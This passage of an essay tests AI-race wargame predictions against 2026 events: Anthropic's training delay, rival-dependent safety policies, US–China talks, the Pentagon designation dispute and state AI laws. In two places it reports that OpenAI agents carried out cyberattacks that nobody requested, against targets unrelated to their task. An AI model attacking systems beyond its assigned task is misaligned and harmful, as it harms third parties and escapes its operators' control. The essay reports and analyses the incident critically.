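It isn't clear that Anthropic gave much up. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the announcement, which came less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). If investors reward caution, a delay may be good business. But one morning's share price is weak evidence about motives, and Amodei had already called for a slowdown before the shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents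 had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested a more mundane explanation, that Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders will be able to check part of this when the next model comes out. If it arrives no later than Anthropic's usual schedule would suggest, the delay probably did the company little harm.

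### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In the laboratory AI race, the rival's previous choice was the most consistent predictor of an Unsafe choice. Some companies have written into their safety policies that their own conduct may similarly depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* by default rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. But in April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protection. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this addition. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

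An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Company | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | "We may adjust our requirements", after publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk |
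| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic | All rivals with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic | A rival adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

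The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said that the company's adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause lets it become less careful, within limits, when a rival is careless. Anthropic's clauses mostly commit it to being more careful when it has a large lead, and so would give up little, or when everyone else is careful too. They don't commit it to a delay when rivals are both close and careless, which is the situation at the centre of the race argument. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

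In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It replaced that policy in February 2026 with one that promises less. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic writes in the current policy that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

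This fits the claim that competition weakens safety commitments, but it differs somewhat from the laboratory results. Participants responded to something their rival had just done, while Anthropic weakened its promise because of what rivals might do. It acknowledges that the situation it fears hasn't arisen yet. Another reason for the rewrite was that Anthropic found its fixed lists of required protections too rigid.

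Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model. Its commitment to delay if it has a large lead probably didn't require this, because Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company's written policy may be a poor guide to its behavior, which could be more or less cautious than the policy requires.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI cut safety work. The Decoder mentions reports in 2025 that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. But the company also uses automated tests, which could make reviews faster without making them worse. We'd need to know how many problems the shorter reviews missed to tell whether OpenAI cut safety work or did it more efficiently.

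Companies can copy careful conduct too. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then became much more interested in those practices. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September 2026, within a day of Amodei's call for a slowdown, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed it, though Nvidia's chief executive had spoken against slowing down.

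Backing a slowdown requires almost no sacrifice, and Amodei has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals' conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes everyone else race faster. We'll learn more from whether another leading developer delays its training than from whether it backs a slowdown.

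### Spending and falling behind

We can't tell from public information whether AI companies overspend, because nobody knows how much winning is worth. In a two-player raffle, each player's equilibrium spending is a quarter of the prize. Two companies that each spend $100 billion are therefore spending the equilibrium amount if winning is worth $400 billion, but twice the equilibrium amount if it's worth $200 billion. Estimates of the value of advanced AI differ by far more than a factor of two.

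It's also hard to test whether laggards take more risk. The leading US companies are so close together that their order can change with each release, and a company may not know its own position when it decides how much testing to do. Anthropic's promise to be especially careful while it has a significant lead suggests that its leaders expect to take more risk without one, but we don't yet know whether the company would follow this plan.

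### Few agreements, and little to break

Agreements to slow down were rare in Intelligence Rising, and so far they have been rare in reality. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they didn't ask for a pause.

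The law can be an obstacle as well as distrust. In the September essay, Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Players in a wargame can sign a pact in half an hour without checking whether competition law allows it, so in this respect the games may make agreement look too easy.

The United States and China have reached small agreements. After a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), the US treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this.

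These talks fit the prediction that serious agreements are rare. They also fit the facilitators' early impression that parties agree more easily when they start early or face a common threat, since a hotline is an early step against a shared danger. They aren't a test of the prediction that parties cheat, because neither government has promised to limit its AI development. Most arms control talks start slowly, so the slow progress here doesn't show that the AI race is causing the delay.

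Americans' disagreements about a deal resemble those in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, where players' recommendations depended on which danger they feared most. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. People outside the exercise can have their own reasons for these positions, but the similarity suggests that RAND's players weren't inventing a disagreement for the game.

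### Chips, theft and attacks

In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. No government is publicly known to have done this. That is only weak evidence against the prediction that runners-up will attack, because the players attacked when a rival was about to win, and no company or country is visibly that close to winning yet.

The clearest hostile measures so far have come from the United States, the country in the lead. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Mowshowitz lists three further bills on chips and exports that Amodei supports. When the US team in the Paris session of Intelligence Rising blocked all chip exports, the moderator ruled that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The lack of an invasion during four years of real restrictions is only weak evidence against that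 ruling, because the restrictions are weaker than the ban in the game and four years is too short to reveal a small increase in a small risk.

Theft is harder to compare. In the games it was very common, and the facilitator saw every attempt. In reality, a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never find out. Anthropic said its delay was partly to protect its model weights better, so the company takes the danger seriously, but that doesn't show how often anyone steals models.

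OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which Amodei attributes to badly aligned AI. No government or rival company ordered the attacks, so the incident doesn't seem to be an example of conflict escalation. Its relevance to conflict is closer to that of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, where players' response depended on whether China or an AI system was behind an attack. If agents like these had hit a Chinese power company during a crisis, officials in Beijing might have struggled to believe it was an accident.

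### A company that wouldn't make the trade

In Intelligence Rising, governments sometimes paid companies to work on autonomous weapons, and companies often wanted favourable regulation in return for cooperating. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic instead wanted assurances that the US government wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

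A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, although a California court had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The government used punishment where the players often used offers, and Anthropic held to its conditions even though doing so hurt it somewhat. The case still fits the broader observation that the American side had trouble getting its companies to cooperate. Anthropic may have acted on principle, or to keep employees and customers who share its views. The case is unlikely to be typical of dealings between AI companies and the armed forces, because quiet deals that satisfy both sides don't end up in court.

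### Laws that follow the companies

Governments in the games mostly reacted late, and American lawmakers have done much the same. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

States have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

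GovAI describes the companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and a state made something similar compulsory 28 months later, slightly longer than the period that one round of Intelligence Rising represents. The laws now influence the companies too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices line up with California's law and the European Union's rules.

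The prediction of slow government therefore fits, but almost any prediction about government and new technology would fit too. Lawmakers may also have had good reasons to wait until companies learned which safety practices work. And the details don't match the game, which has one US government team and no role for the state legislatures that passed the laws or the courts that ruled on the Pentagon's designation.

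The US government can also act quickly. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. A wargame facilitator who assumed that governments always lag behind would not have anticipated this.

### Why the record settles so little

The predictions are too vague to be proven wrong, because no one specified beforehand how long a delay must be to count as slowing down. A supporter of the race argument can point out that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so the company is still racing. A sceptic can answer that, under that argument, no company would slow down alone, yet Anthropic did.

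The conclusion also depends heavily on which events are included. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026, taken alone, would suggest that competition outweighs caution, while the delay in November would suggest the opposite. Public announcements add to this bias because companies announce delays and new safety teams but don't usually announce that they skipped a test. A fairer sample would include every major model released since 2023, with the length and findings of its safety tests, but companies would have to disclose much more for anyone to compile it.

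No real developer has yet faced the situation in which players behaved worst, with a finished AGI and a rival close behind.

Games can also change the decisions they are meant to predict. Some AI company staff have played Intelligence Rising, and the people who design games can influence decisions too. The AI Futures Project, which runs its own tabletop exercise, wrote about restricting the use of new models in AI research before Amodei proposed waiting periods. Lifland doesn't claim that Amodei got the idea from the group, and others could have thought of it independently. But if the group's work did influence Anthropic, the company's conduct is partly a result of such exercises and can't be used as an independent test of their predictions.

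Researchers could measure this influence. When more people at a company want to play than there are places, the organisers could choose the players by lottery, then ask all the applicants the same questions six months later, such as how long the company should delay a dangerous model and how likely its rivals are to do the same. If the players' answers differed clearly from the other applicants', the game probably changed the players' minds.

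### Writing the predictions down first

A fair test needs yes-or-no questions that someone outside the project can answer by a fixed date. The table gives examples.

| Question | Deadline | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Will another leading US developer announce that it has delayed training by at least a month for safety reasons? | 30 June 2027 | Copying careful conduct |
| Will OpenAI announce that it has relaxed its requirements because of a rival's release? | 31 December 2027 | Copying unsafe conduct |
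| Will the United States and China publish a joint text that limits the training or deployment of AI? | 31 December 2027 | Agreements |
| Will a government publicly accuse another of sabotaging an AI data centre? | 31 December 2027 | Attacks |

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a believer in the race argument gives the first question a 5% chance and a sceptic gives it 40%. If another developer announces a delay, the believer scores 0.90 and the sceptic 0.36. If none does, the believer scores 0.0025 and the sceptic 0.16. Forecasters do best by giving their honest probabilities, because exaggerating their confidence worsens their expected score.

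To find out whether games improve forecasts, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of predictions based on the games with that of predictions by people who didn't play, and with the assumption that companies and governments will keep doing what they did last year. If the game-based predictions aren't more accurate than that assumption over a few dozen questions, the games may still be useful for training, but we shouldn't use them to forecast.

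Predictions of rare events will remain hard to test. If the chance of an attack on a rival's AI project is 3% a year, there is a 74% chance of seeing none in ten years ($0.97^{10}$), so a forecaster who said 0% would probably score slightly better than one who correctly said 3%. Researchers may have to score predictions of the steps that would come before an attack, such as public threats against data centres or military exercises that rehearse striking them.

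Publishing the predictions could change what companies do, especially if executives read the forecasters' work. The researchers could avoid this by giving the predictions to an independent body, which would record the date and keep each one sealed until its deadline had passed.
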